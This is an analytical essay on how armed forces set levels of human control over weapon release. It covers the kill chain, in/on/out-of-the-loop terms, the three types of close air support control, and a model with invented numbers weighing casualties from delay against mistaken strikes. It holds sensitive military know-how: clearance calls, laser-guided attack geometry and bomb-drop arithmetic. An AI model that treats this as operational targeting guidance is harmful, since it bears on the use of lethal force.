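# Levels of human control over weapon release, and how commanders and operators choose among them

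## What it means to clear a weapon for release

Weapons release authority is the power to permit the use of a weapon against a target. A commander holds this authority and often delegates it to a staff officer, a controller near the front line, a pilot or a missile crew. Armed forces attach conditions to it that range from strict to loose, and a control tier is one level in that range. The strictest tier requires a qualified person to watch an aircraft line up on a target and approve that one attack. In the loosest, a commander sets an area, a period and a kind of target, and crews or machines may fire within those limits without further approval.

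Different branches have their own tiers of control, and their terms do not correspond directly. Air forces use three numbered types of clearance for attacks close to friendly troops. Air-defence crews work under standing orders that widen or narrow their freedom to fire. Diplomats and engineers debating autonomous weapons ask whether a human is in, on or out of "the loop". Comparing these systems requires knowing what happens in an attack and at which points a person can decide.

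### From a report to an impact

US forces divide an attack into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), which soldiers call the kill chain. The manual behind the sequence is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60*, whose latest public edition is from 2018. The Pentagon has revised it since then, most recently in April 2026, without releasing the text, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV.

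Suppose a surveillance drone shows three trucks beside a tree line. In the find step, analysts decide whether the trucks deserve a closer look. They can keep watching, pass the trucks to the planners of a later day's strikes, disregard them, or add them to the list of things nobody may attack. If the analysts stay interested, they turn more sensors on the trucks to fix them, which means establishing what they are and exactly where they are. This step matters a great deal because once someone has written down "three enemy supply trucks", everyone at later steps tends to treat them as enemy supply trucks. Someone then has to track the trucks, and if they disappear behind a hill, the analysts go back to fixing them, or even to finding them.

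Permission comes in the step called "target." Staff officers check the trucks against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement (the standing orders on when force is allowed) and the no-strike list. They estimate the harm to civilians nearby, choose a suitable weapon, and take the result to whoever has the authority to approve it. An aircrew must then receive and understand the order. The Joint Chiefs want identification done before the engagement and continued throughout, in case something changes. If a farmer's family climbs down from the second truck, the attack ought to end, even if it has been fully approved.

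A decision may remain even after the crew releases the weapon. A revision of *Joint Publication 3-09.3*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's close air support manual, added a discussion of aborting after launch. A crew that is still guiding a laser-guided bomb may be able to steer it away from the target in its last seconds, but it cannot redirect an unguided one. After the strike, someone assesses the damage and may recommend another attack.

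A human can choose the target, identify it, permit release, or abort, and often a different person does each. The time between these steps also varies. The crew of an armed drone may find and fix the trucks almost at once and get a much shortened approval. For strikes planned in advance, approval comes long before the aircraft reaches the target. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes a daily tasking order, whose detailed planning generally begins 72 hours before it takes effect. Once the joint commander has approved the planned missions, the air commander passes the authority to engage down to the crews, who must follow the order's special instructions, the airspace rules and the rules of engagement. A pilot sent to bomb a bridge on that order may release without further approval, but has to wait for approval if diverted to the trucks an hour later.

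### Authority, coverage and sight

People who say that one arrangement gives "more control" than another usually mean one of three things, sometimes without noticing which. They may mean that a more senior or better qualified person holds the authority, that each approval covers a single attack (per-attack clearance) rather than a batch (blanket clearance), or that the person approving can see what is about to be hit.

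A senior commander may have a worse view of the target than a junior one. A general who personally approves every strike may be looking at a grainy video or listening to a summary, while a captain in a cockpit may have the trucks in plain view. For fleeting, high-priority targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff would give the authority to whichever command post has the best information and a direct line to the crews, and they expect a lower post to be faster. But they also recognize that the same decision may need slower and more detailed coordination in a limited operation, where killing a civilian may do more harm than losing a target.

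A single approval can cover many attacks. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work 2021), by former US deputy secretary of defense Robert Work, gives the example of the CBU-105, which US forces used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It is an air-dropped dispenser that glides to a group of armoured vehicles and releases 40 small submunitions, each of which looks for a vehicle and attacks it. A human decides once to attack the group, and up to 40 separate attacks follow, over as much as 15 acres if the dispenser opens high. Having humans clear each attack would take 40 operators, each watching one submunition, with seconds to act. Work thinks this absurd, and for this weapon he is surely right.

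An operator can also approve every attack individually while exercising almost no judgement. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) quote the US delegation to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which described an operator "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" that the weapon system recommends. The delegation thought such an operator exercises little judgement, if any. The United States had a reason to make this point, since it prefers to speak of human "judgment" and resists the word "control", but the argument does not depend on that motive.

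A tier can therefore be close in one respect and loose in another. In Type 2 control, one of the three numbered types in close air support, a controller must clear each attack individually but may do so without seeing the aircraft or the target. In a kill box, a mapped area that commanders open for attack during set hours, one approval covers whatever enemy vehicles a pilot finds before the box closes, though the pilot may have an excellent view of every one.

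### Positive and procedural control

An older distinction, separate from those above, is between positive and procedural control. Under positive control, a person follows and directs the particular attack as it happens. Under procedural control, rules, areas and times set beforehand govern the attack, and nobody needs to follow it individually.

Close air support, meaning air attack on enemies near friendly ground forces, relies on positive control. The U.S. Air Force wants each element controlled in real time to prevent friendly fire. Striking the bridge listed on the tasking order is closer to procedural control, and so is using a kill box, which the Air Force recommends setting up in advance so that crews can deal quickly with targets nobody predicted.

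Positive control can fail if the radio stops working or if the person controlling the release is distracted because they are tired, under fire, or handling four aircraft. Procedural control can fail if conditions on the ground have changed since the rules were set. For example, an area with no friendly troops at noon may have a patrol in it at two. Real operations mix the two methods. A crew may cross several areas under procedural control before reaching a controller who takes over by voice.

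### In, on and out of the loop

The newest vocabulary comes from engineering. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces it to drawings by Thomas Sheridan, who studied how people supervise remote machines. In a control loop, a sensor reports to a controller, the controller instructs a motor, and the motor changes what the sensor reads. Sheridan extended the loop to pass through a person, who was then literally "in the loop".

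*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023), written for the US Air Force's research laboratory, gives the current definitions of three levels of human control. With a human in the loop, the system takes no action until a human approves it, which suits decisions with long gaps between them. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and guides it, which suits events too fast for individual approval. With the human out of the loop, the machine observes and acts on its own, perhaps after some initial guidance, which may be the only choice where regular communication is impossible. For weapons, the human is usually considered on the loop if they can stop an engagement, and out of the loop if no one can intervene after activation.

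The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines three terms that each correspond roughly to a term in the loop vocabulary, but US government policy is not based on that vocabulary.

| Loop phrase | Nearest US category | US definition in brief | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Semi-autonomous weapon system | Engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected | A drone that finds a target and waits for the operator's decision |
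| On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | Selects and engages targets itself, but operators can step in and end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable | The Patriot air-defence system in its automatic mode |
| Out of the loop | Autonomous weapon system without supervision | Once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator | CAPTOR, a 1979 deep-water mine that listened for submarines and released a torpedo |

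The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive used the phrase "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new version dropped the word "human". The change seems less significant than it sounds, because the Pentagon's glossary defines an operator as a person. The wording may change again, since the White House ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to review and update the directive within 90 days.

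The match in the table between the loop phrases and the US categories is rough. The US categories overlap, since a supervised autonomous weapon is one kind of autonomous weapon. They are also mainly about who picked the target, while the loop phrases are about whether a person can approve or stop an attack. As Work explains it, a human chooses the target before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon chooses the target itself after a human activates it.

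A "fire and forget" homing missile shows the difference. A pilot selects an enemy aircraft, launches the missile and turns away. The department classes the missile as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target, and "semi-autonomous" is usually translated as "in the loop". But the pilot may have no way to stop the missile after launch, and in that case "out of the loop" is equally accurate by the ordinary test.

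"A target" can also mean more than a single object. An operator may select a specific target group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and let the weapon pick out the individual vehicles. A class of target, such as every tank of a certain model, does not count as a specific group. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* tests this distinction with the example of a drone swarm launched at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The definition does not settle whether the swarm may still attack them one by one as members of the original formation.

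A machine's design also doesn't determine which tier it works in. Anduril, a US arms maker, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, because the drone can carry out the whole mission and the operator can intervene. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator makes the final decision on every target. If that account is right, people are choosing to run the drone at a tier of closer human control than its design requires.

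### Where to draw the loop

Some officers think the vocabulary can't be fixed. Joseph Chapa, an Air Force lieutenant colonel who was his department's first chief responsible AI ethics officer, argues that whether a human is in the loop "depends upon where we draw the loop". Brennan Deveraux, whose US Army War College monograph *A Human-Centric Framework* (2026) is the source of that quotation, goes further. He argues that a human is always in the loop, because humans design the weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it.

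Chapa is right about the phrase "in the loop", because who is in the loop depends on how much of the operation it covers. A loop that covers only the last ten seconds of a homing missile's flight has nobody in it, but one that covers the whole afternoon, from the first sighting of the trucks, may include a dozen people. This ambiguity is useful to officials. NDTV reported that the unpublished targeting manual of April 2026 describes a future shift from systems in which humans initiate actions to ones in which AI initiates them under human monitoring. Asked about it, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", but the reply didn't specify which decisions are critical.

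But if designing and emplacing a weapon is enough, as Deveraux argues, then the submarine-hunting mine has a human in the loop just as a rifle does, and the phrase no longer distinguishes between weapons. Wilson and colleagues suggest dropping the idea of a loop and asking instead who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening makes any difference. They are writing mainly about civilian decision software, and a remotely piloted aircraft does have a loop of Sheridan's sort, but their questions apply to weapons too. We can check authority, coverage and sight for any given approval, wherever the loop is drawn. It is harder to say whether judgement during planning can replace judgement at the moment of attack, and Deveraux's case that it can should be considered separately.

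Commanders and operators often use a looser tier of control when a closer one is available. If the closer tier is safer, why don't they use it?

Closer control can keep a bomb off a friendly patrol, but it can also delay an attack while the patrol is being overrun. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore list harm to friendly forces among the dangers of not engaging, and the Department of Defense states that reducing failures to an acceptable level does not mean never engaging. Work gives two more reasons to doubt that closer control is always safer. He cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which mistaken identification led to about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces, and humans made most of those mistakes. He also warns that requiring live supervision of every guided weapon could push commanders toward unguided ones, which need no supervision but are less accurate.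 Work is arguing for wider use of autonomous functions, and the Afghan figure cannot show what would have happened in the same cases under looser control, though it does show that human decisions can be wrong. US close air support doctrine does not rank its three types of control by risk.

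## The three types of control in close air support doctrine

The Pentagon no longer ranks its forms of clearance from safest to riskiest, although the numbering of the three types may suggest that Type 1 is the safest and Type 3 the riskiest. It once used a similar ranking, and the change can be seen in successive editions of the manual, Joint Publication 3-09.3, especially the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Close Air Support* (2014).

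The person who clears these attacks is usually a joint terminal attack controller, a service member whom the US military has certified to direct aircraft from a forward position. A specially trained airman in another aircraft, the forward air controller (airborne), can do the same work. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Counterland Operations* (2020), only these two kinds of controller may provide any of the three types of control. If a unit has neither, an unqualified soldier can still request an attack outside the three types, but should tell the crew about the missing qualification. The ground commander then has to accept the added risk, and the crew bears more of the responsibility for avoiding harm to friendly troops.

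### What each type requires

All three types of control begin with much the same steps. The controller gives the crew a "game plan", which names the type of control, and then reads a standard nine-line briefing that includes the target's elevation, its location and the position of the nearest friendly troops. The crew reads back the elevation, the location and any restrictions. The controller and crew then make sure that they mean the same target, a step called correlation that is required on every attack.

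In Type 1, the controller must see both the target and the attacking aircraft for every attack. The crew calls "in" as it starts the final run. The controller finds the aircraft, waits until it has finished manoeuvring, and judges from its path where the weapon will go before deciding whether to allow the release. The U.S. Air Force lets the controller use the naked eye or binoculars for this, but not a video feed on a laptop.

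Type 2 also requires a decision on every attack, but the controller cannot see the target, the aircraft at the moment of release, or both. If the target is out of sight, a scout, a drone or the attacking crew must supply accurate, current information about it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list night, bad weather, high altitude, long-range weapons and friendly troops already under fire as typical conditions for Type 2.

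In Type 3, the controller approves several attacks at once and sets limits on them, such as an area, a time period, a direction of approach or a particular set of targets. Target information must be as good as in Type 2. The Air Force calls this approval a "blanket" clearance.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the controller see the aircraft? | Yes, on every attack | No | No |
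| Must the controller see the target? | Yes, directly | No, if another source gives accurate real-time information | No, on the same condition |
| What one approval covers | One attack | One attack | Several attacks within stated limits |
| Words of approval | "Cleared hot" | "Cleared hot" | "Cleared to engage" |

"Cleared hot" lets an aircraft release at a specific target on one pass only. "Cleared to engage" lets the crew start and continue attacks within set limits. Controllers also say "continue" to keep an aircraft coming without letting it release, "continue dry" for a pass that will end without a release, and "abort" to stop. They have to say "cleared" only when they want a weapon released, because a pilot who heard it on a dry run might release one.

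Even a "cleared hot" call can cover more than one aircraft, since the controller may clear a whole flight at once if two jets attack together. The distinction between per-attack and blanket clearance is therefore slightly less sharp than it appears from the numbered types.

### One orchard, three clearances

Suppose four mortars in an orchard are shelling an infantry company 900 metres to the south. A controller is with the company, and two jets are overhead.

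On a clear afternoon, with unguided bombs, the controller might use Type 1. The controller can see the orchard clearly through binoculars. The first jet runs in from the west, parallel to the company's front. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend this approach near friendly troops because a bomb that falls long or short will then miss them. The pilot calls "in", and the controller finds the jet, sees that it is lined up on the orchard, and says "cleared hot". One bomb hits the first mortar. For the second mortar, the controller has to find the jet, judge its path and give clearance again.

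If the same attack took place on a cloudy night, the controller could see neither the jets nor the orchard. Suppose, though, that a scout on a nearby hill has measured the mortars' position with a laser rangefinder and is still watching them. The controller would then use Type 2 control. Because the target information comes from one remote observer, the location should also go through the commander's staff, who can check that the target is valid. The crew still calls "in" before each release and waits for "cleared hot". As in the afternoon, the controller decides on each of the four attacks separately, but now relies on spoken reports.

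Under Type 3 control, the controller tells the crew to attack only the mortars, only inside the orchard, on an east–west heading, within the next 15 minutes. The crew repeats the restrictions. Once satisfied that the crew has found the right orchard, the controller says "cleared to engage". The crew reports "commencing engagement", attacks all four mortars, and reports "engagement complete". Neither has to speak between those two reports, but the controller keeps following the attack by eye, radio or data link and can still call it off.

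A crew that hears nothing from the controller may not release under Type 1 or Type 2, but continues its attack under Type 3. If a friendly patrol enters the orchard after the first bomb under Type 3, the controller has to notice it and get an "abort" call through before the next release. The Joint Chiefs treat steering a weapon away after release as a last resort, because the fall usually takes less than 30 seconds. However, Type 3 gets bombs onto all four mortars sooner, which matters because the company is under fire the whole time.

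A separate instruction covers what the crew must see. In a "bomb on target" attack, the crew must find the target or a mark near it. In a "bomb on coordinate" attack, the crew sends the weapon to a set of coordinates and does not need to see the target. People easily confuse this instruction with the type of control, which concerns the controller and, as the Joint Chiefs note, imposes no requirement on the crew. Either method can go with any type, and the manual's six worked examples include each combination once.

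### Who picks the type

The commander of the supported ground troops chooses the type of control. This commander is responsible for every weapon the aircraft use and delegates release authority to the controller for specific engagements. Staff officers assess the risks and make recommendations. The commander then gives the controller guidance or, under certain conditions, lets the controller choose the type. More senior commanders may forbid particular types, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff prefer that they give guidance and let the lowest-level commander decide, since that commander knows the situation best.

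One controller can use two types at once, for example by clearing helicopters under Type 2 when they attack from a position the controller can't see, while watching jets under Type 1. A controller can also change the type during a mission, but has to coordinate the change with the staff who approved the attack, because the type is part of what they approved.

A controller who wants to change the type of control should do so before the crew calls "in" under Types 1 and 2, or "commencing engagement" under Type 3. After that, the controller should abort the attack and brief the crew again. This loses a pass while the mortars are still firing, but it guards against a misunderstanding. If the controller switches the orchard attack from Type 3 to Type 2 while a jet is already running in, and the crew misses the message, the crew will release when ready while the controller believes that nothing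 can fall without another "cleared hot".

The choice of control type depends on the tactical risk assessment, a running judgement about how much danger to friendly troops and civilians is acceptable. The Joint Chiefs list the factors to consider but assign them no weights. Some concern people, such as how well trained the unit and its staff are and how far the commander trusts them. Many concern information: how old the reports are, what is missing from them, whether the radios work, and whether the staff know where friendly troops, civilians and the enemy are. The commander also considers enemy air defences, the weapons on the aircraft, whether the target is moving, and how hard it will be for a crew to find.

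Distance from friendly troops also matters. For each weapon, planners estimate the distance at which a friendly soldier's chance of incapacitation falls to 1 in 1,000. An attack inside that distance is "danger close", and the ground commander must personally accept the risk by having the controller pass the commander's initials to the aircrew.

No single factor determines the type of control, not even a report that friendly troops are under effective fire. A commander might prefer Type 1 because the crew speaks another language or because nobody trusts that kind of aircraft in this role. The same commander might need Type 2 an hour later because missiles have forced the aircraft too high to be seen from the ground. Insisting on Type 1 then could mean asking the crew to change its attack so that the controller can see the aircraft, which may bring it back within range of the missiles.

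### Why no type has a fixed level of risk

The Joint Chiefs of Staff say twice, in discussing risk assessment and again in discussing the types, that specific "levels of risk should not be associated with each type". They explain that the situation determines the risk, and that satellite positioning and digital targeting under Type 2 may protect people better than Type 1 would.

Watching the aircraft gives real protection because an unguided bomb starts with the aircraft's speed and direction at release, then falls under gravity. Ignoring air resistance, a bomb that leaves a level aircraft at speed *v* and height *h* lands a distance *v*√(2*h*/*g*) ahead, along the aircraft's track, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 200 metres per second and a height of 1,000 metres, the distance is about 2,900 metres. To bomb the company instead of the orchard, the jet in the example would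 have to point about 18 degrees too far south. A controller with binoculars has a fair chance of seeing an error of that size and calling "abort". An error of five degrees is harder to see, but it would move the bomb only about 250 metres.

A satellite-guided bomb steers itself toward its stored coordinates, whichever way the aircraft was pointing. If somebody has entered the company's position instead of the orchard's, the bomb will turn toward the company even if the jet makes a flawless pass over the orchard. The controller couldn't detect the error by watching the jet. The Joint Chiefs therefore note that controllers should not use Type 1 for weapons guided by satellite or by inertial navigation, which relies on motion sensors inside the weapon.

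In a "bomb on coordinate" attack, the useful check is listening to the readback. Every aircraft that will release a weapon must read back the target's elevation and location from its own system or from the weapon, because reading them from a notepad would show only that the crew had written them down correctly. The crew may not change these values after the readback.

Correct digits still don't help if the original measurement was poor. US forces grade target locations by the radius of the circle that has a 90 percent chance of containing the real target. In the best of six categories the radius is 6 metres or less, and in the worst it is over 305 metres. In the orchard example, an error in the worst category could be a third or more of the distance to the company, and nobody could detect it by looking at the jet.

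Laser-guided weapons are somewhere in between. They home on laser light reflecting from the target, so the coordinates matter less, but the direction of attack matters a great deal when the laser is on the ground. A weapon that flies in almost directly over the person holding the laser may home on that person instead. The Joint Chiefs prohibit laser-guided attacks from inside a 20-degree wedge that extends from the target and is centred on the line to the ground laser, unless the situation leaves no alternative. A controller who can see the approaching aircraft may be able to catch an attack from the wrong direction.

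The Joint Chiefs also state that the three types are "not ordnance specific", which seems to conflict with a rule that excludes a large class of weapons from Type 1. The sensible reading is that no weapon automatically requires a particular type, although some weapons make Type 1 pointless.

The U.S. Air Force argues that verifying the target before the attack is the most important protection. A controller using Type 2 who can see a laser spot on the target, or live video from the aircraft's targeting camera, may be better able to protect friendly troops and civilians than one trying to use Type 1 by watching a jet at high altitude. The Joint Chiefs' account of civilian casualties supports this view, since they name failure to identify the target correctly as the main cause of unintended harm. If the four "mortars" are farmers' irrigation pumps, the attack will kill the farmers even if the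 controller watches the whole bombing run.

The Joint Chiefs still think that seeing the aircraft helps when everything else is the same. Under Types 2 and 3, they want controllers to make every effort to see it if the situation allows, as "an additional measure of safety". But they reject comparisons of the types that ignore the circumstances. Type 1 with an unguided bomb and a hurried controller may or may not be more dangerous than Type 2 with a guided bomb and good video.

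### How the wording changed

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Close Air Support (CAS)* (1995) divided weapons release authority into "positive control" and "reasonable assurance" rather than numbered types. Positive control could be direct, in which case the controller observed the attack, or indirect, in which case the controller relied on someone else who could observe it. Reasonable assurance covered attacks in which the crew could not receive a final clearance, perhaps because of jamming or because the aircraft was flying too low for the radio. The crew could then continue if it already had its target information and the ground commander, the controller and the crew were all confident that friendly troops were safe.

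These forms had an explicit order of preference. Crews and controllers were to use positive control to the maximum extent possible, and direct control whenever possible. Indirect control was "not the preferred method" and needed the ground commander's authorization. The overall joint commander had to set the conditions for reasonable assurance in advance, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that this form of control increased the chance of hitting friendly troops.

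The 1995 scheme's categories of direct control, indirect control and reasonable assurance correspond poorly to Types 1, 2 and 3. Direct control included some attacks in which the controller could not see the aircraft and confirmed its target by other means, which would be Type 2 today. Reasonable assurance was a fallback for when no clearance arrived, whereas in Type 3 the controller deliberately gives one clearance for several attacks. The 1995 scheme had no ordinary procedure for clearing several attacks this way.

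The three types appeared in the next edition, published under the same title (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2003). Its list of changes included a detailed discussion of the types, the new term "terminal attack control", and a definition of the joint terminal attack controller. Determining the type became a step in the coordination between the controller and the unit's command post, and units were to review the type for each target when they rehearsed. The revision also added guidance on satellite-guided weapons, so these weapons probably prompted the new scheme.

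The instruction not to attach risk to a type seems to have become firmer over time. A U.S. Marine Corps training text describes the types as procedures "with associated risk", which a reader could easily take to mean that each type has its own level of risk. This may be older wording, but the text is undated, so it cannot show when the change happened. The instruction was unambiguous by 2014, when the Joint Chiefs, who had revised the manual in 2009, revised the discussion of the types again.

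The Joint Chiefs also replaced a fixed rule with a judgement about the situation when they redefined "troops in contact". In 1995, a controller was to apply the term to friendly troops within one kilometre of the target. In 2014, it applied to friendly troops under effective fire at any distance.

Another edition followed in June 2019. In 2020 the Air Force wrote that the level of risk is "not directly tied" to a type of control. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart dated 25 March 2025, lists *Close Air Support* as a current publication but gives no edition date. Online access to the current text requires a military identity card.

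NATO's counterpart publication, ATP-3.3.2.1, uses the same three types. US commanders serving under an alliance command should follow the alliance's procedures where the United States has ratified them. A Dutch controller and an American pilot who have never met should therefore understand "Type 2" in the same way.

### From the manual to the radio

The manual is good evidence that the Joint Chiefs want local commanders to weigh each situation, using the controller's visual checks where they are informative and other checks where they are not. Commanders must follow the manual unless they judge that exceptional circumstances require otherwise. According to the U.S. Air Force, the specific procedures for each war belong in that war's special instructions and rules of engagement, so a commander in Afghanistan might have had more or less freedom than the manual offered.

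The manual also does not show how people use the freedom they have. Brady (2020), a major writing on the air-power site *From Balloons to Drones*, argues that aircrews and controllers habitually use more control than the danger to friendly troops justifies. He thinks that only some close air support missions need the control they typically get, and that the habit would badly slow US and NATO forces against a strong enemy. Similarly, under Air Force doctrine, an attack far enough from friendly troops to need no detailed coordination should not use close air support procedures, not even Type 3. But commanders did use Type 3, the loosest type, on a large scale in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Armed Overwatch*.

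The guided-weapon rule makes such records harder to interpret. A controller whose aircraft carry only satellite-guided bombs has no proper reason to use Type 1, so a long run of Type 2 attacks may reflect the weapons available more than anyone's willingness to take risks.

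## Why a commander may pass over the safer option

A closer control tier can produce fewer mistaken attacks and still lead to more deaths, because troops under fire have to wait for it and the controller may have to stand somewhere dangerous to watch the attack. A commander may therefore be right to choose a looser tier. US doctrine does not weight the relevant factors. Adding weights, even made-up ones, helps distinguish cases where a looser tier is better from cases where it only looks better.

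### Adding up the losses

Suppose a commander counts everything in expected casualties, meaning the number of casualties multiplied by their probability. An expected loss of 0.02 is then two casualties in every hundred attacks of the same kind. For one attack, the loss *L* is

*L* = *pH* + *rt* + *c*

Here *p* is the chance of an error that harms people the attack should have spared, and *H* is the number of people such an error harms. Friendly troops suffer *r* casualties per minute of waiting, and they wait *t* minutes. The last term, *c*, is the expected number of casualties among controllers.

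Every number in this example is invented.

| Invented values | Closer tier | Looser tier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful error | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| People harmed by an error | 10 | 10 |
| Minutes of waiting | 6 | 2 |
| Expected controller casualties | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| **Total loss at 0.02 casualties per minute** | **0.150** | **0.081** |
| **Total loss at 0.002 casualties per minute** | **0.042** | **0.045** |

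At 0.02 casualties per minute, the troops take about one casualty every 50 minutes. Under the closer tier, mistakes contribute 0.020 to the loss, waiting contributes 0.120 and danger to the controller contributes 0.010. Under the looser tier, these amounts are 0.040, 0.040 and 0.001. The looser tier doubles the chance of a mistake but cuts the total loss by almost half, from 0.150 to 0.081, because most of the loss under the closer tier comes from waiting.

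At a tenth of that rate, the closer tier is slightly better. It prevents 0.020 casualties from mistakes, but it adds 0.009 from extra danger to the controller and four more minutes of waiting. The two tiers break even when those four minutes cause 0.011 casualties, which is 0.00275 per minute, or about one casualty every six hours. Above that rate, the looser tier is better.

The tier affects only part of the delay before an attack. *Beyond Close Air Support* (Pirnie, Vick and colleagues, 2005), a study by the research institute RAND, assumed two minutes to assign aircraft to a call for help and another two for an F-16 or A-10 to deliver its first weapon after arriving. The flight comes between those steps, and at the speed the study assumed, an F-16 needs nearly three minutes to cover 40 kilometres. The flight takes equally long under any tier, and the controller can do some of the checking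 during it. A longer delay only does harm unless it reduces the chance of error. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also tell controllers not to delay an attack for more precise coordinates if the ones they have will produce the desired effect.

Enemy fire may seldom be heavy enough to justify a looser tier. RAND's researchers thought air support was seldom critical to the survival of ground troops, except for special operations forces, because most units can defend themselves until it arrives. In September 2009, however, insurgents ambushed Afghan forces and their US trainers in the Ganjgal Valley in eastern Afghanistan. According to Truthout's *Officers Absent as Afghan Ambush Killed Five US Troops*, the official investigation found that officers' failure to provide effective artillery and air support contributed to the deaths of five Americans and nine Afghans. *Did Fratricide Fears Stop Fire Support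 at Ganjgal?* (2010) recounts that the artillery fired four salvoes early on and that officers then refused every further request. One officer refused because he was unsure where the friendly troops and a nearby village were.

Nobody at Ganjgal was choosing between Type 1 and Type 3. The official summary, DVIDS's *Ganjgal investigation findings released*, attributes the delay to the severity of the fight and to planning that had left out the right people. Still, when the officer refused, waiting was very dangerous and the chance of error was high. The deaths show that waiting can be deadly, but not how many people would have died if shells had been fired without that information.

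### Justified and unjustified avoidance

Now suppose the commander counts mistaken harm at half weight, perhaps because the likely victims are foreign civilians. At 0.002 casualties per minute, the weighted loss is 0.032 for the closer tier and 0.025 for the looser tier. The commander picks the looser tier, even though its full loss is still higher, at 0.045 compared with 0.042 for the closer tier.

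A commander is justified in avoiding the closer tier if the looser one has the lower expected loss when every harm counts in full, judged on what the commander could have known at the time. The choice is unjustified if the looser tier has the lower expected loss only because the commander has discounted a harm or ignored available information. In this example, halving the weight on mistaken harm lowers the break-even rate from 0.00275 to 0.00025 casualties per minute, and the commander chooses wrongly at every rate in between. A much smaller bias can also reverse the choice. At a rate of 0.002, any weight below 0.85 does so, as does a controller who exaggerates the danger to controllers by more than a third.

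The wrong choice adds only 0.003 expected casualties per attack, or about one extra casualty in 330 attacks, so nobody could notice the difference from a single mission.

War on the Rocks, a defence website, quotes a task force commander's review of a killing on the ground, with no air controller involved, in which a company commander seems to have passed over the safer option without justification. The company commander had ordered warning shots to find out whether the people he was watching were enemies. They neither fled nor threatened anyone, but he authorized lethal fire anyway, and it killed a civilian named Naiz Mohamed. The task force commander found no sign that manoeuvring to identify them would have put the unit at unacceptable risk. Waiting would have done very little harm, and a closer look might have saved Mohamed's life.

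Commanders can also use too much control. If a commander gives mistaken harm double weight, the break-even rate rises to 0.00775. At 0.005 casualties per minute, that commander would insist on the closer tier, even though its full loss is 0.060, against 0.051 for the looser one. Brady, an A-10 pilot, describes a convoy attack, based on a real one, during the campaign against Islamic State. The controllers were hundreds of kilometres away on a satellite radio, and they used Type 2 although the nearest friendly troops were 40 kilometres from the target. Clearing each bomb separately could hardly have protected those troops. It might have protected civilians, whom Brady mostly leaves out of the argument.

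Under the definition, a foreign civilian counts as much as a soldier on one's own side, which some commanders would dispute. Armed forces don't leave the question entirely to them. A 2009 directive in Afghanistan, reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, required US troops to assume that civilians were present in any village where the Taliban had taken refuge, and barred them from calling in air strikes if they had any doubt. In effect, it raised the weight on mistaken harm. In the same magazine's *No Micromanagement of Iraq Campaign, Air Boss Says*, Lieutenant General John Hesterman, the air commander during the later campaign in Iraq, said that pilots who saw the enemy firing on coalition forces needed nobody's approval to strike. He also said that concern for civilians was a major reason for the restrictions on other strikes. His rule fits the model, since waiting is most dangerous for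 troops under fire.

### When the reviewer runs out of time

The example assumed that closer control halves the error rate. It can do so only if the person approving each attack has time to look at it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on reviewing the output of AI systems, expresses the limit as

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

where *V* is the number of cases, *L* is now the time a proper review takes, and *C* is the reviewer's available time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reviewer needs 60 seconds to judge a proposed target. Working without a break, the reviewer can judge 60 an hour. If 180 arrive in an hour, the reviewer has 20 seconds for each, and can either glance at them all or examine 60 and wave through the other 120. A human still approves every attack in both cases.

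If glancing raises the closer tier's error rate from 0.002 to the looser tier's 0.004, the closer tier is worse however often the enemy fires, because it produces as many mistakes as the looser tier, with a longer wait and more danger to the controller. A commander would then be justified in avoiding it, although adding reviewers or proposing fewer targets might be better than either tier.

There is good evidence from patent examination that hurried reviewers become lenient. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) followed patent examiners through promotions that reduced their time per application. The examiners scrutinized applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. The size of the effect may not carry over to weapon release, because patent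 examiners don't work under fire and their mistakes don't kill people. The direction is still worrying, because a more lenient reviewer of weapon release would let more bombs be dropped.

One remedy is to choose which cases a person sees. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) describes a rule for a machine that sorts radar contacts into hostile and non-hostile. For each contact, the machine compares the expected loss from its own answer with the expected loss from a human's, given how busy the human would be. It then refers the contacts where a human would reduce the loss most. Volunteers needed about 12 seconds per contact, or ten in two minutes, and the rule rarely sent them more than nine out of 30. A commander could similarly keep per-attack clearance for doubtful targets near friendly troops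 and use blanket clearance elsewhere. But the rule depends on knowing how quickly human accuracy falls as workload rises. Kaza and colleagues measured this beforehand, and few commanders could do the same.

Another remedy is to give controllers fewer tasks. RAND calculated that giving two controllers to every US Army Special Forces team would take 540 controllers, 460 more than the Air Force had available. Pirnie and colleagues therefore proposed that ground units identify and locate their own targets, so that controllers could concentrate on assigning targets to aircraft and clearing releases.

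### Blame, habit and training

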